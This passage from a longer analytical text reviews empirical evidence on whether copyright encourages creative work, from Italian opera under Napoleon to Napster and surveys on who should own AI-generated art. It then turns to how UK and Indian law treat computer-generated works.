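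Their criterion would also give authors more protection than copyright does now, because an imitation of someone's style could infringe without copying a sentence. This would raise Landes and Posner's second cost. Liang and Lu note that their definition of a generator could apply equally well to human creativity, in which case the criterion would apply to many novelists too.

### Quantities that nobody has measured

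The worked example depends on two numbers that economists don't have for AI works. The first is the full cost of a success, including the time people spend on outputs they throw away. Reimers and Waldfogel say that whether fixed costs are still high enough to justify copyright is "largely unstudied." Publishers and record companies that sell AI output could supply the figures from their accounts, though they have little reason to publish them. The second is what a seller earns before copies appear. The 20% in the example is an assumption, and the true share might be much smaller for a digital file that anyone can copy within minutes. If the seller earned only $10 before copies appeared, even the $20 story would need protection.

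The value of the head start may also depend on how people sell the work. A subscription service that sends customers something new every day loses little when someone copies yesterday's story, but a company that sells one expensive AI-generated game could lose nearly everything if someone copies it.

Displacement is just as uncertain. To estimate it, economists would need to know how many people who read an AI story would otherwise have bought a human one, and how many would have read nothing. They would also have to put a value on the variety in human work. No one knows how much more developers would invest if customers could own the output, or how much millions of protected AI texts would burden later authors. In the example, the 49 failures cause no deadweight loss because nobody wants them, but each would have a copyright. Its owner could accuse a later writer of copying it, and that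 writer would have to pay a lawyer to show that any resemblance was a coincidence.

Economists have been more successful at estimating how copyright affects what people publish when the works are human-made, because legislatures have changed the length and strength of copyright many times and there are records of what was published before and after. Those estimates don't apply directly to AI works, because they measure how authors with high fixed costs respond to more revenue, and someone who can make a story for a cent may respond quite differently.

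## Natural experiments on whether copyright produces more works

If a country strengthens its copyright law and then publishes more books, the law may be the cause, or more people may have learned to read. To separate such causes, economists look for natural experiments, in which a legal change affects some places or works but not others, for reasons unrelated to how much people would have created anyway. Suppose one state adopts copyright and goes from two new operas a year to five, while a neighbour without copyright goes from two to three. The neighbour's increase suggests that the first state would have gained one opera a year without the law, and that copyright accounts for the other two.

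This comparison works only if both states would have changed by about the same amount without the change in law. Economists can check whether the two states followed similar trends beforehand, but they can't rule out that something else affected one of them at the same time as the law.

Modern changes in copyright law offer few good natural experiments. Li, MacGarvie and Moser (2018), in *Dead poets' property*, point out that legislatures usually extend copyright because the owners of unusually valuable old works lobby for it. Disney lobbied hard for the American extension of 1998, when its Mickey Mouse cartoon *Steamboat Willie* was five years from losing protection. Copyright also lasts so long that few works are still on sale when it ends. Of 10,027 books published in 1930, fewer than 2% were in print in 2001. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from wars and legal accidents.

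### Italian opera under Napoleon

In 1800 an opera took a lot of work to write, and once it opened, other theatres could copy the score. Without copyright, a composer typically got a fee from the theatre that commissioned the opera and nothing from later productions elsewhere. Copyright let the composer charge for those productions too.

Napoleon's campaigns brought copyright to some Italian states but not others, largely because of when he won his battles. Lombardy and Venetia got a French-style copyright law in 1801, which protected works for the composer's life plus ten years. States that France took over after 1804 instead got Napoleon's new civil code, which didn't cover copyright. *Copyrights and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020) uses this difference to study 2,598 operas that premiered in eight Italian states between 1770 and 1900.

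They found that states with copyright began to produce significantly more new operas than states without it. The operas were also better, judging by their initial success and how long people kept performing them. This suggests that composers were not producing more operas simply by taking less care over each one.

Only two of the eight states adopted copyright early, so anything peculiar to Milan or Venice could distort the comparison. An earlier version of the study also found that copyright attracted composers to the states that offered it. If a composer moved from Naples to Milan and wrote the same opera there, Milan gained one opera and Naples lost one, so the gap between them grew by two while Italy's total stayed the same. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from composers moving rather than from new work. The study is still probably the best evidence for the incentive view,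 because it compares places with and without copyright, which hardly any modern study can do.

Some states later extended their terms, and Giorcelli and Moser found no benefit from extensions beyond the composer's life. Such an extension earns money only if audiences still want the opera decades later, and the composer doesn't live to receive it. Longer terms may still have had a small effect, which would be hard to detect in data on a few states. But the same data did show an effect from the first grant of copyright, so any effect of the extensions was probably much smaller.

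### The price of a longer copyright

In 1814 the British Parliament passed an Act to clarify which books publishers had to deposit with research libraries. A member of Parliament who was also an author used it to lengthen copyright. Until then, copyright had lasted fourteen years under the Statute of Anne, plus another fourteen if the author was still alive. The Act gave every book twenty-eight years, or the author's lifetime if that was longer.

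Few authors of the time lived long enough after publication for the lifetime rule to help them much. The law mainly benefited the copyright owners of books whose authors had died early, because their term doubled from fourteen years to twenty-eight. Li and her colleagues compared the change in these books' prices after 1814 with the change for books by living authors. Better literacy or cheaper paper should have affected both groups, so neither can easily explain a difference between them.

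Li and colleagues found that doubling the copyright term was associated with a price increase of roughly 50%. A publisher with a long copyright can sell an expensive edition to the keenest readers for years before bringing out a cheap one, because rivals cannot print their own editions until the copyright expires.

For books by authors who had already died, readers paid more and got nothing new in return. The Act might still have encouraged living writers, because their heirs or publishers would now hold the copyright for longer if the writer died soon after publication. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018) cites contract data showing that publishers paid authors more when copyright became stronger, so at least part of the gain reached the people it was supposed to encourage. The Italian evidence on extensions suggests that those authors may not have written more as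 a result. Macaulay made a similar point about Samuel Johnson.

The price effect may not be the same size today. Two studies compared bestsellers from just before 1923, which had lost their American copyright, with bestsellers from just after, which were still protected. Paul Heald found no difference in price across his full sample, while Imke Reimers found that the copyrighted books cost more.

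### Reprinting German science books

During the Second World War, the American government seized copyrights owned by enemy nationals and let American publishers bid for licences to reprint German science books. The licences lasted six months and could not be extended, so a publisher that charged too much risked competition from the next licensee. Publishers still paid royalties, but to the government. Prices fell by 25% on average, and a three-volume handbook of biological methods went from $128 to $84.50.

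In the study's published version, Biasi and Moser use the programme to estimate how much copyright had held back later research. They had a list of 334 reprinted books, 274 in chemistry and 60 in mathematics. Scientists writing in English benefited most from the cheaper American copies, so Biasi and Moser compared their citations of these books with citations by authors writing in other languages. American science was growing quickly, which would have raised English-language citations of almost anything. They therefore also compared the reprinted books with Swiss-owned books in the same fields, which American publishers could not reprint because Switzerland was neutral.

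English-language citations of the reprinted books rose by 67% relative to these comparisons. The American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021) reports an absolute increase of 0.202 citations per book per year, or about one more citation every five years. The percentage is large partly because scientists had seldom cited the typical book before.

Other evidence suggests that price was the reason. In their 2018 draft, Biasi and Moser report that by 1956 both rich and poor libraries held the reprinted books, whereas the Swiss books remained concentrated in the wealthy libraries of Yale and Chicago. Citations rose most near libraries that had acquired the reprints. Universities within 25 miles of a reprinted book later produced 2.2 times as many mathematics PhDs a year as universities farther away. The effect was larger in mathematics than in chemistry, as one would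 expect if a shortage of laboratories also held chemists back.

Scientists were always free to use the theorems and reactions in these books, but they had to read the books first, and copyright kept them expensive. The rule that ideas are free to use therefore protects access less than it seems to when the only convenient source of an idea is expensive.

The programme does not show that science would be better off without copyright. The German authors had written their books before the seizure and had not foreseen it, so it could not have discouraged them from writing those books. If governments seized copyrights every few years, some authors and publishers would presumably stop producing such books.

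### Reusing a baseball magazine

The reprint programme lowered prices, but Nagaraj (2017), in *Does Copyright Affect Reuse?*, studied material that everyone could already read for free, so any effect had to come from the restriction on copying. In December 2008 Google Books put every back issue of *Baseball Digest* online, with the publisher's consent. Issues published before 1964 were in the public domain because the magazine had failed to renew their copyright, while later issues had their copyright renewed automatically by law. Nagaraj counted how often Wikipedia editors cited each year's issues.

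Before the scans appeared, they hardly cited the magazine at all. By 2012, an average year's issues had the following number of citations:

| Type of citation | Public domain (1944–63) | In copyright (1964–84) |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing an image | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Using the text | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| Total | 21.0 | 10.3 |

Citations dropped sharply at the legal boundary, with the 1963 issues gaining about 51 after 2008 and the 1964 issues about 17. If Wikipedia's editors were just more interested in older players, citations should have declined gradually from one year's issues to the next. Nagaraj's main estimate is that being in the public domain raised citations by 135% of their average level. For readers who want a more conservative estimate, he recommends a figure of about 32% from a different model.

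Almost all the difference came from pictures. An editor can restate in their own words that a player hit 30 home runs, but can't do the same with a photograph. Pages about less famous players were affected most, perhaps because there were fewer other pictures of those players. Pages about players from the copyrighted period also gained 20% less traffic than they would have otherwise, which suggests that readers noticed the difference.

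Most of the reuse began only around 2011. One editor told Nagaraj about finding a free picture of the player Brooks Robinson from an old issue and realising there must be others. The pictures had been available for years, but the editors didn't use them until they knew they could. Wikipedia is unusually careful about copyright, so the effect would probably be smaller on websites whose users post whatever they find.

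### Books that go out of print

Defenders of long copyright terms sometimes argue that a work needs an owner who will keep it on sale. Heald (2014), in *How Copyright Keeps Works Disappeared*, tested this with a random sample of fiction that Amazon was selling new. More of the books dated from the 1880s than from the 1980s. According to Downes.ca's *The Hole in Our Collective Memory*, library catalogues show that publishers released about eight times as many books in the 1980s as in the 1880s.

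The sample contained 2,266 titles, and public-domain works accounted for 72% of the editions. That figure overstates their share of the different books readers could find, because Heald also found that the average public-domain book had four times as many editions as the average copyrighted one.

This is weaker evidence than the reprint programme, since books from the 1880s and 1980s differ in much more than their copyright. But age alone should make the older books less available, and Biasi and Moser cite findings by Heald and Reimers that books just under the 95-year copyright limit are less likely to be on sale than books just over it. That difference is hard to explain except by the expiry of copyright.

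Old hit songs are an exception, since most are easy to find on iTunes and YouTube. Heald suggests that two court rulings explain the contrast. In a case about Disney's *Fantasia*, a court read an old licence to use music in a film as also covering home video. In a case about electronic books, the courts held that an old licence to print a work "in book form" did not include the right to sell it as an e-book. Book publishers therefore had to find authors or their heirs and make new agreements, which may not have been worth the trouble for a novel that would sell forty copies. If Heald is right, copyright reduces availability less when somebody clearly has the right to sell the work.

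These losses can't be weighed directly against the gain in operas, because nobody knows how many citations or missing reprints one good opera is worth. The studies of price and reuse also looked only at works that already existed. To set the best copyright term, an economist would need to know how copyright affected both the creation of works and the public's access to and reuse of those same works.

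### Music after Napster and film in India

File sharing weakened copyright in practice without changing the statute. After Napster appeared in 1999, anyone with an internet connection could get recorded music without paying. Joel Waldfogel wrote in a summary on the economics site VoxEU that the industry's revenue had fallen by about a third. If musicians and record companies depended on that revenue, the amount of good new music should have fallen too.

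In *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, Waldfogel (2012) used critics' lists, radio airplay and sales to look for a decline in the quality of new music. He combined 88 critics' lists of the best music, such as *Rolling Stone*'s 500 best albums, and counted how many entries came from each year since 1960. He used airplay and sales to measure how well each year's music lasted. For example, if five-year-old songs got more airplay in 2008 than in 2004, that suggests 2003 was a better year for music than 1999.

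After Napster, the critics' index stayed level, and the measures based on airplay and sales rose. Each measure has weaknesses. Critics may take decades to agree on what was good, and if listeners in the 2000s became keener on recent songs, Waldfogel's method would count this change in taste as an improvement in the songs. But these weaknesses are unrelated, so it is unlikely that together they hid a collapse.

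Waldfogel attributes this to recording, promoting and distributing music having become much cheaper. He later reported that the number of new songs more than tripled with digital technology. In *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books, and Television*, he adds that nobody can reliably predict which works will succeed, so when more people can afford to try, the best results get better. A record company in 1985 had to guess which few bands to record, and it must have turned down some that would have been very good.

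His evidence has no comparison group like the Italian states without copyright, because file sharing reached nearly everyone at about the same time. It therefore shows the combined effect of weaker protection and lower costs. Music might have improved even more if costs had fallen and people had kept paying for it.

In India's film industry, by contrast, piracy arrived before cheap digital production. Between 1985 and 2000, video recorders and cable television spread across the country and made it easy to watch films without paying the producers. Telang and Waldfogel (2018), in *Piracy and new product creation*, found that revenues fell by a third to a half for films of similar popularity. The number of new films, which had grown steadily from 1960 to 1985, then fell markedly. They estimate that each 10% fall in revenue reduced the number of new films by 2% to 7%.

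Cable television also gave people other things to watch, so piracy may not have caused the whole loss of revenue. The incentive view depends only on the second step, from lower revenue to fewer films, so the cause of the loss matters less to it. Television would matter more if it had also hired away directors and actors, because there would then have been fewer films even if cinemas had kept their audiences. The study has no unaffected group of films for comparison, so it can't rule this out. Before it appeared, Waldfogel joked on Digitopoly that one could see the harm from piracy everywhere except in the evidence about creation, so the Indian result is also unusual.

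Nor does it show that film always needs strong protection. Conversable Economist's *Digitization of Media Industries* (2017), citing Waldfogel's work, reports that American producers made about 500 features in 1990, 1,200 in 2000 and nearly 3,000 in 2010. Digital technology had lowered the cost of making a film by then, and output rose even though piracy was easier than ever. Most of these films presumably had small budgets, however, and a producer who needs $100 million still has to worry about recovering it.

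### Whether the findings apply to AI-generated works

Output rose most clearly when creators of works that were expensive to make first received copyright, and fell most clearly when an industry's revenue dropped but its costs did not. Both results fit the economic models, in which copyright matters most when a creator has a large fixed cost to recover. None of these studies covered creators with almost no such cost, like the person who asked a chatbot for the lighthouse story.

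Music after Napster is the closest parallel to AI-generated music, since it combined weak protection with a sharp fall in costs, and people produced more. Musicians in 2005, however, had lost control only over what private listeners did. They could still sue a company that used their song in an advertisement without permission, and a film studio still had to pay them for a licence. Many also earned money from concerts. Someone who sells an unprotected AI-generated song has no claim against the advertiser or the studio, and probably has no fans who would pay to see them perform. Waldfogel's results therefore show that output can survive much weaker copyright, but not that it can survive without any.

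The Italian and Indian findings apply more directly to AI-generated works that are expensive to make. A company that spends a year and several million dollars on a game with AI-generated art and dialogue is more like a film producer than like the chatbot user.

Anyone who wants to reuse a protected work has to find its owner and arrange a licence. Goold mentioned this burden, and it is no lighter when the work was cheap to make. Nagaraj's results suggest that it would be heaviest for images, which are among the most common things people make with AI. The editors he studied were also slow to start, which suggests that an unclear rule could deter reuse almost as much as copyright does. If nobody can tell whether a picture is AI-generated or only AI-assisted, cautious people won't reuse it.

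On the other hand, protecting AI-generated works would probably harm readers and later creators less, because most of these works are easier to replace. The editors needed a photograph of a particular player, and British publishers in 1814 could raise the price of a dead poet's book because readers wanted that poet.

Better evidence may be difficult to get. Lutes's 2025 volume on AI, whose contributors include Nagaraj, Telang and Waldfogel, sets out what economists would need to measure but does not measure it. One reason for the difficulty is that a person who generates songs today can upload them everywhere at once, whereas an opera in 1801 had to open in a particular state, under that state's law. If one country began to protect generated songs, its law would affect only part of what their creators earned. If the law also covered foreign works, creators in countries without protection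 would benefit too, and researchers could no longer use those countries to see what happens without it.

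## Laboratory experiments on creators and surveys of the public

Researchers can test how a reward affects creative work by randomly assigning people to work with or without it. Apart from chance differences, only the reward then separates the two groups, whereas in a historical case such as Milan in 1801, other events could also have affected the outcome. But the tasks in experiments are small. Participants write a short poem or play a word game for a few dollars, while a novelist who spends three years on a book may be giving up a salary to do it. Experiments can therefore show how people react to rewards and rights, but they can't predict how many novels are written because of copyright.

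### Whether rewards make people more creative

The psychologist Teresa Amabile argued for many years that rewards can make creative work worse. She distinguished intrinsic motivation, which is interest in the work itself, from extrinsic motivation, such as money or praise. In a 1985 study she asked 72 writers to write two short poems. Between the poems, some of the writers spent a few minutes ranking intrinsic reasons for writing, such as enjoying self-expression. Others ranked extrinsic reasons, such as the financial security that a bestseller can bring, and the rest did neither. Twelve poets judged the results and rated the second poems of the extrinsic group as clearly less creative.

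Amabile and two colleagues also asked 23 artists to each choose ten works they had made on commission and ten they had made for themselves. Experts judged the commissioned works less creative but technically just as good. This was not a randomised experiment, and artists may accept dull commissions because they pay well. Copyright may do less harm to intrinsic motivation than commissions do, because a client tells the artist what to make, whereas copyright lets a novelist write what she likes and earn money from anyone who wants to read it.

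Robert Eisenberger, another psychologist, made the main challenge to Amabile's view, arguing that rewards do harm mostly when people get them for doing a task regardless of how well they do it. In his experiments, children and students who learned that a reward depended on originality became more original. Amabile herself later accepted that some rewards can support intrinsic motivation. Copyright doesn't fit neatly with either rewards for doing a task or rewards for originality. Nearly every text qualifies for it, but it earns money only if people want to buy the text, so it rewards popularity more than originality.

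The law could instead demand more creativity before it grants a right, as patent law does by refusing obvious inventions. Buccafusco, Burns and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Tests of Intellectual Property Laws' Creativity Thresholds*, tested whether such a threshold changes how creatively people work. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. According to Miettinen (2017), in *Creative Output in a Market Context*, they found that a high threshold spurred creativity. This fits Eisenberger's argument but gives less support to current copyright law, which sets a very low threshold. A high threshold might also discourage people outside the laboratory, since a novelist who missed it could lose three years' work rather than the few minutes a participant loses.

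The human authorship requirement is also a kind of threshold. To get copyright in the lighthouse story, a user must rewrite enough of it to count as an author of the new version, and some users might do so. But meeting the requirement depends on who supplied the expression, not how creative it is, so a user could qualify with changes that make the story worse. De Rassenfosse and his colleagues feared something similar when they predicted that firms would use AI in less useful ways to qualify for protection.

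Amabile's findings are most relevant to people who generate stories or pictures for fun, since they have some enjoyment to lose. Listening to 10,000 generated songs to find the best one is tedious, and few people would do it unpaid.

### How much creators overvalue their own work

People usually demand more money to give up something they own than they would have paid to get it. Economists call this the endowment effect. In *Valuing Intellectual Property*, Buccafusco and Sprigman (2010) set up a market for poems to look for this effect in creative work, and found that authors wanted much more for their poems than buyers would pay.

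Buccafusco and Sprigman's next experiment, reported in *The Creativity Effect* (2011), separated owning a work from having made it. They asked people to price a painting's chance of winning a prize. Some had painted the picture, some owned a picture by someone else, and some were potential buyers. According to *Critiquing Buccafusco & Sprigman's The Creativity Effect (2011)*, from the British copyright research centre CREATe, painters valued the chance at $74, owners at $40 and buyers at $17. No buyer offered enough for any painter or owner to sell.

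Buccafusco and Sprigman attribute the painters' prices to irrational optimism about the quality of their work. CREATe notes that the painters' confidence in their pictures explains only part of the difference.

On the incentive view, this optimism means that a weaker copyright might encourage almost as many books, because authors who overestimate their chances may write for a smaller reward than economists would expect. But if optimism also leads owners to ask too much, people who offer a fair price to reuse a work may still be refused. The cost of copyright would then be higher than in the earlier worked example, where the owner chose the most profitable price. Professional sellers probably make this mistake less often, since a publisher that sells hundreds of licences learns what people will pay.

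In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2024) used an online art competition to test whether people take less pride in a picture that took one sentence to request. Of their 432 American participants, 264 made an image with the generator DALL-E 3. They spent about six minutes on average, and half generated no more than two images before choosing one. The creators of the ten highest-rated images won $25 each.

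Entrants rated their own images, on a scale from 0 to 10, about 1.7 points higher than rival entrants did and 2.0 points higher than people who hadn't entered. They may have been trying to win, because the ratings decided who got the money. However, they did not mark down their rivals' images, though doing so would also have helped them win. If they really thought their own images were better, copyright in AI-generated images would create very many owners who ask too much for works that took them minutes to make.

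### Building on other people's words

Copyright also affects people who want to build on existing work. In *Intellectual Property Rights Hinder Sequential Innovation* (2015), Brüggemann, Crosetto and colleagues studied this with a game resembling Scrabble. At the University of Göttingen, 192 participants played in groups of four for 25 rounds. In each round, a player could buy a random letter and then either make a new three-letter word or add one letter to any word already in the game. A player who extended a word earned the value of the whole new word, so extending a word usually paid better than making a new one.

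In half the groups, players could charge others for building on their words. Suppose one player makes "cat," which is worth 5 tokens, and sets a fee of 60%. Another player who turns it into "chat," worth 9 tokens, pays the first player 3 and keeps 6. (The actual game was in German.) In the other groups, everyone could extend any word for free. In half the groups of each kind, players could also message each other, which might have helped them agree on low fees.

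| | No fees | Fees allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Average value created per group, without messages | 288 | 205 |
| Average value created per group, with messages | 252 | 189 |
| Extensions per three-letter word, without messages | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Extensions per three-letter word, with messages | 4.6 | 2.8 |

Fees reduced the value created by 29% in groups without messages and by 25% in groups with them, though the second difference could more easily be due to chance. The groups had bought about the same number of letters, so they had invested equally. Where there were fees, players made more short words and built less on one another's work. They passed up extensions that would have earned them more, even after the fee, than the moves they chose. The size of a group's fees made no measurable difference, which suggests that people disliked paying at all. But only 24 groups had fees, so a modest effect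 would be hard to detect.

The game does not test the main argument for copyright, because players earned the full value of a word as soon as they made it and lost nothing when others built on it. A novelist, by contrast, loses sales when a pirate edition appears. The experiment therefore measures one drawback of exclusive rights in a setting where creators hardly need them. Brüggemann and colleagues also describe an experiment by Joy Buchanan and Bart Wilson in which participants created colours and could trade them. Participants produced the largest number of shareable goods when they had intellectual property, although prices also rose. Some people still created without it, but others took what they had made.

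The word game also restricts later creators more than copyright does. A player can't make "chat" from "cat" without using all three of its letters, but a novelist may borrow another writer's premise for free. The game is a better model of software, where one program often has to include another's code. Fees on AI-generated pictures would probably do less damage, since most such pictures are easy to replace.

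### What Americans think copyright is for

American courts say copyright exists to encourage creative work. In *The Public Perception of Intellectual Property* (2014), Mandel asked 1,719 American adults to judge disputes over artistic works and inventions and to explain their answers. They could choose natural rights, incentives or the promotion of personal expression as their reason, or give their own. He concluded that the public sees intellectual property mainly as something creators are naturally entitled to.

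A different answer emerged when researchers added preventing plagiarism to the list. Mandel, Fast and Olson (2015), in *Intellectual Property Law's Plagiarism Fallacy*, asked 116 people on Mechanical Turk to rank four reasons for having such laws. This group was younger and more liberal than the country as a whole, so Fast, Olson and Mandel (2017), in *Intuitive intellectual property law*, repeated the question with 506 adults chosen to resemble the American population. The table gives the share of people who ranked each reason first:

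| Reason | Mandel and colleagues | Fast and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing plagiarism | 37% | 39% |
| Natural rights | 26% | 24% |
| Incentives | 26% | 21% |
| Personal expression | 11% | 16% |

Only about a fifth of the representative sample put the official American purpose first, while 63% put either plagiarism or natural rights first, both of which concern what people owe an author. But adding one option changed the most popular answer, so these rankings depend heavily on which options the researchers offered.

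Mandel and colleagues also asked 443 people about specific cases of copying. They found that 52% would allow copying part of a work's expression and 37% would allow copying a complete work. If the copier credited the creator, 62% would allow it across both kinds of case, although giving credit is not a legal defence to infringement. Fast and colleagues found the same pattern, and think it explains why more than six million YouTube videos carried messages such as "no copyright infringement intended."

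The evidence about credit is weaker than it first appears, because people became more lenient by about the same amount when the copier made no money or was copying for education as when the copier credited the creator. Each participant also judged the same case several times with one favourable fact added, which may have encouraged them to soften their answer each time. Mandel and colleagues also asked fifty people an open-ended question about what makes copying unacceptable. About 40% mentioned its financial effects and 28% mentioned a failure to credit the creator.

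Creators care about credit too. Mandel and colleagues cite experiments in which creators gave up significant payments to have their names on their work. Catanzaro's proposal to build copyright around attribution might therefore be popular with both creators and the public.

People who think copyright is meant to prevent plagiarism have little reason to want it for the lighthouse story. A stranger who reprints the story and says where it came from takes credit from nobody. The user is more likely to plagiarize, by claiming to have written it, and requiring people to label AI-generated work would address this more directly than giving the user a copyright.

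Most people also know very little about copyright law. On a ten-question quiz, participants in the representative survey averaged 3.3 correct answers, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. This is a problem for the incentive view, because a right can't encourage people who don't know they have it. Denying copyright to AI-generated stories also won't discourage users who wrongly believe they own them. Ignorance matters less for film studios and publishers, which employ lawyers.

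Fast and colleagues point out that people are less likely to obey a law they disagree with, so public opinion is good evidence of which rules people will accept as legitimate. It is much weaker evidence of what authors are owed. Mandel and colleagues described a case in which someone buys a song, adds a short introduction and emails it to several people, and 59% of respondents would allow this. Few people who believe in a songwriter's natural rights would give up that belief because of this result, so they can't treat a majority that agrees with them as proof either.

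### Who people think should own AI-generated art

Lima and colleagues also asked participants in their competition who should have the right to display and copy each image. Participants could choose as many answers as they liked. These are the approximate shares who chose each one:

| Who should have the right | Commercial use | Non-commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| The user | over 60% | over 60% |
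| Artists whose work trained the model | 50% | 50% |
| The company that developed the model | 33% | 41% |
| The AI model | 19% | 27% |
| Anyone | 9% | 58% to display, 47% to copy |

American law lets anyone sell copies of a wholly AI-generated image, but only 9% of answers supported that. Most people evidently wanted someone to have more control than the law gives. Half included the artists as well as the user, so the public seems to prefer something closer to shared ownership than to ordinary copyright.

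Participants may have supported artists partly because they had first read that image generators learn from human-made paintings and photographs. Lima and colleagues reasonably reply that an explanation without this fact would be incomplete, but most people who use an image generator don't read one first. The questions also didn't ask how millions of artists could share control of one picture. Some participants may have wanted developers to pay artists for using their work in training, and named artists as owners because that was the closest answer available.

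Self-interest had little effect on these answers. People were no more likely to name the user as an owner when they were the user. Users were more willing than rival entrants to let anyone display their image. They also rated themselves 0.8 points lower as authors, on a seven-point scale, than rival entrants rated them. Lima and colleagues suggest that users may have wanted to avoid blame if an image caused trouble. Users may also have recognized that they had contributed little.

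Creators may have been influenced by self-interest, since their odds of giving the artists whose work trained the AI a right to sell copies were about half those of people who hadn't made an image. This difference was only just statistically significant. No money depended on the questions about ownership, although the quality ratings decided who won $25. The study therefore can't show whether people who support artists' rights in principle would share their own earnings with those artists.

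An earlier result suggests that the public doesn't think every contribution deserves a share of the rights. Mandel asked people about a songwriter who used advice from another songwriter, where the advice accounted for about 20% of the finished song. Only 39% would give the adviser a share of the rights, and 47% would not. The user of an image generator may contribute less than that adviser, but no human in the songwriter's position competes for the rights. People may name the user as owner partly because the other candidates are a company, a machine and a large group of strangers.

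### How describing an AI changes who gets the credit

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with an AI system, for $432,500. Publicity credited the algorithm, although several people had made decisions that led to the picture. Epstein and colleagues (2020) found in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* that describing an AI system as more like a human agent than a tool led participants to give the artist less responsibility for the work and the technologist more.

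Credit therefore moved from one person to another although neither had acted differently. This is a reason to be careful with any single survey figure, including the 60% who named the user as an owner. The same choice of words comes up in law, where Thaler called his machine autonomous and the 1978 commission compared computers to typewriters. Neither description shows how much of a particular work a person determined.

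*Beyond ethics and aesthetics* (2026) discusses a third description of the AI, as a collaborator. The person gives direction and chooses among the results, while the system produces variations. This description fits many AI-assisted works better than "tool" or "agent" does, but it exaggerates the person's role in the lighthouse story, because that person did not choose among variations.

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave users of an AI model more credit for a good result when the model had been trained further on the users' own earlier writing.

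Suppose the novelist trains a chatbot on her previous books and then asks it, in one line, for the lighthouse story. Most people would probably give her more credit than they would give a stranger who typed the same line into an ordinary chatbot. The labour and personality theories can explain why, since years of her work and some of her style went into the result. Under the American rule, she would still have no copyright in the new story's sentences because she didn't determine them.

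## Evidence from places that protect works without a creative author

A few countries give copyright to works that no person wrote. The United Kingdom has done so since 1988, so it should be a good place to test whether such a right leads people to make more works or invest more in AI. Other laws protect sound recordings and databases because somebody paid to produce them, whether or not anyone was creative.

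### The British rule on computer-generated works

Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as its author. The copyright lasts 50 years from creation. The Act gives this deemed author no moral right to be named, so Parliament evidently did not think it was recognising anyone's self-expression.

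According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the author of something made with a general-purpose AI system will usually be the person who typed the prompt. A British user who asked for the lighthouse story may therefore own the copyright in it for 50 years.

Lord Young, the minister responsible for the 1988 law, told Parliament that it was the first copyright legislation in the world to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. He wanted people to be able to invest in AI systems "with confidence." The government also had in mind statistics, weather maps and the output of expert systems (programs that applied specialists' rules to a problem). These were valuable, but it was unclear whether ordinary copyright covered them.

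Section 9(3) covers only original works, and since it was passed, British courts have adopted a test of originality from EU law. Under that test, a work must be its author's own intellectual creation and reflect the author's personal touch. A work with no human author can hardly meet it, so on a literal reading the section protects nothing. The government thinks a court would be unlikely to read it that way, because Parliament clearly meant the section to have some effect. But it accepts that nobody knows how a court would define an original work made wholly by a machine.

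The best-known case on section 9(3), *Nova v Mazooma* (2006), concerned coin-operated pool games. David Jones had designed one called Pocket Money, and his company sued the makers of two rivals. Jones had drawn the table, balls and cue, and his program combined the drawings into each picture on the screen. In the judgment, published by The National Archives, the judge reasoned that either Jones or his program had created these pictures. If the program had, section 9(3) made Jones the author, because he had devised the look of the game's elements and the rules for combining them, and had written the code. The player changed what appeared by turning a knob and timing each shot, but was not an author, since "all he has done is to play the game." Jones's company still lost. Out-Law News' *Pool games did not infringe the game that inspired them, says court* (2006) reports that the judge found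 the rival games looked and played differently.

By analogy, the developer of a chatbot might own the lighthouse story, contrary to the government's view. But the analogy is loose, because Jones had drawn everything that could appear on the screen, while the chatbot's developer had never thought of a lighthouse keeper. Unlike a pool player, someone who asks for a story is also trying to get a work made. The judge also did not have to decide whether a picture with no human author could be original, because Jones had drawn all the parts himself.

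### India's separation of originality from authorship

The UK government lists India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore as having similar protection, and *Redesigning Copyright Protection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Sun, 2022) adds Ireland. Courts in these places have hardly tested the rules either. The most informative decision so far is from India's Copyright Office, which on 31 August 2026 refused to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the picture at issue in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler's Indian application named his AI system DABUS as the author.

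The Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, judged the work's originality from the picture and treated the identity of its author as a separate question. Business Standard's *AI Copyright* (2026) reports that he found a particular arrangement of forms, colours and tones, and no sign that it reproduced an earlier work. That met the Indian standard, which requires a minimum of creativity and no copying. His approach avoids the British contradiction, because a picture can meet this standard even if it expresses nobody's personality.

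Under Indian law, the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created." Pandit held that this was Thaler, who had designed the system, chosen how to train it and supplied the photographs and text it learned from. Thyagarajan reports that Thaler's side compared DABUS to companies and Hindu idols, which Indian law can treat as persons, and that Pandit rejected the comparison. Given the chance to correct the application, Thaler would not do so unconditionally, so the Office refused it, and he has appealed. Thyagarajan's *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* reports that the court asked for a response on 26 November 2026 and will hear the case further in March 2027.

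The decision leaves it unclear who would own the lighthouse story in India. Thaler was both developer and user, and he said he had given the system no prompt. Pandit's reasons mostly concern building the system, which would favour a chatbot's developer. But he also wrote that the law recognises the "mastermind" behind a work, which could mean the person who wanted a story about a lighthouse keeper.

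Mishra (2026), in *Who owns the machine's imagination?*, expects that a generic prompt such as "draw a landscape" would not be enough, but that a carefully refined series of prompts might be. Mishra relies partly on an earlier case in which the Office registered an AI tool called RAGHAV as co-author with its user, Ankit Sahni, who is now one of Thaler's lawyers, and then withdrew the tool's status. A requirement of human skill is hard to reconcile with the August decision, which found originality in the picture alone.

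None of this shows whether the Indian rule has ever led anyone to make anything. Thaler's application had been pending for four years by April 2026, when the Delhi High Court told the Office to process it without further delay. Few businesses can have planned around a rule that took so long to apply.

### The British search for evidence of benefit

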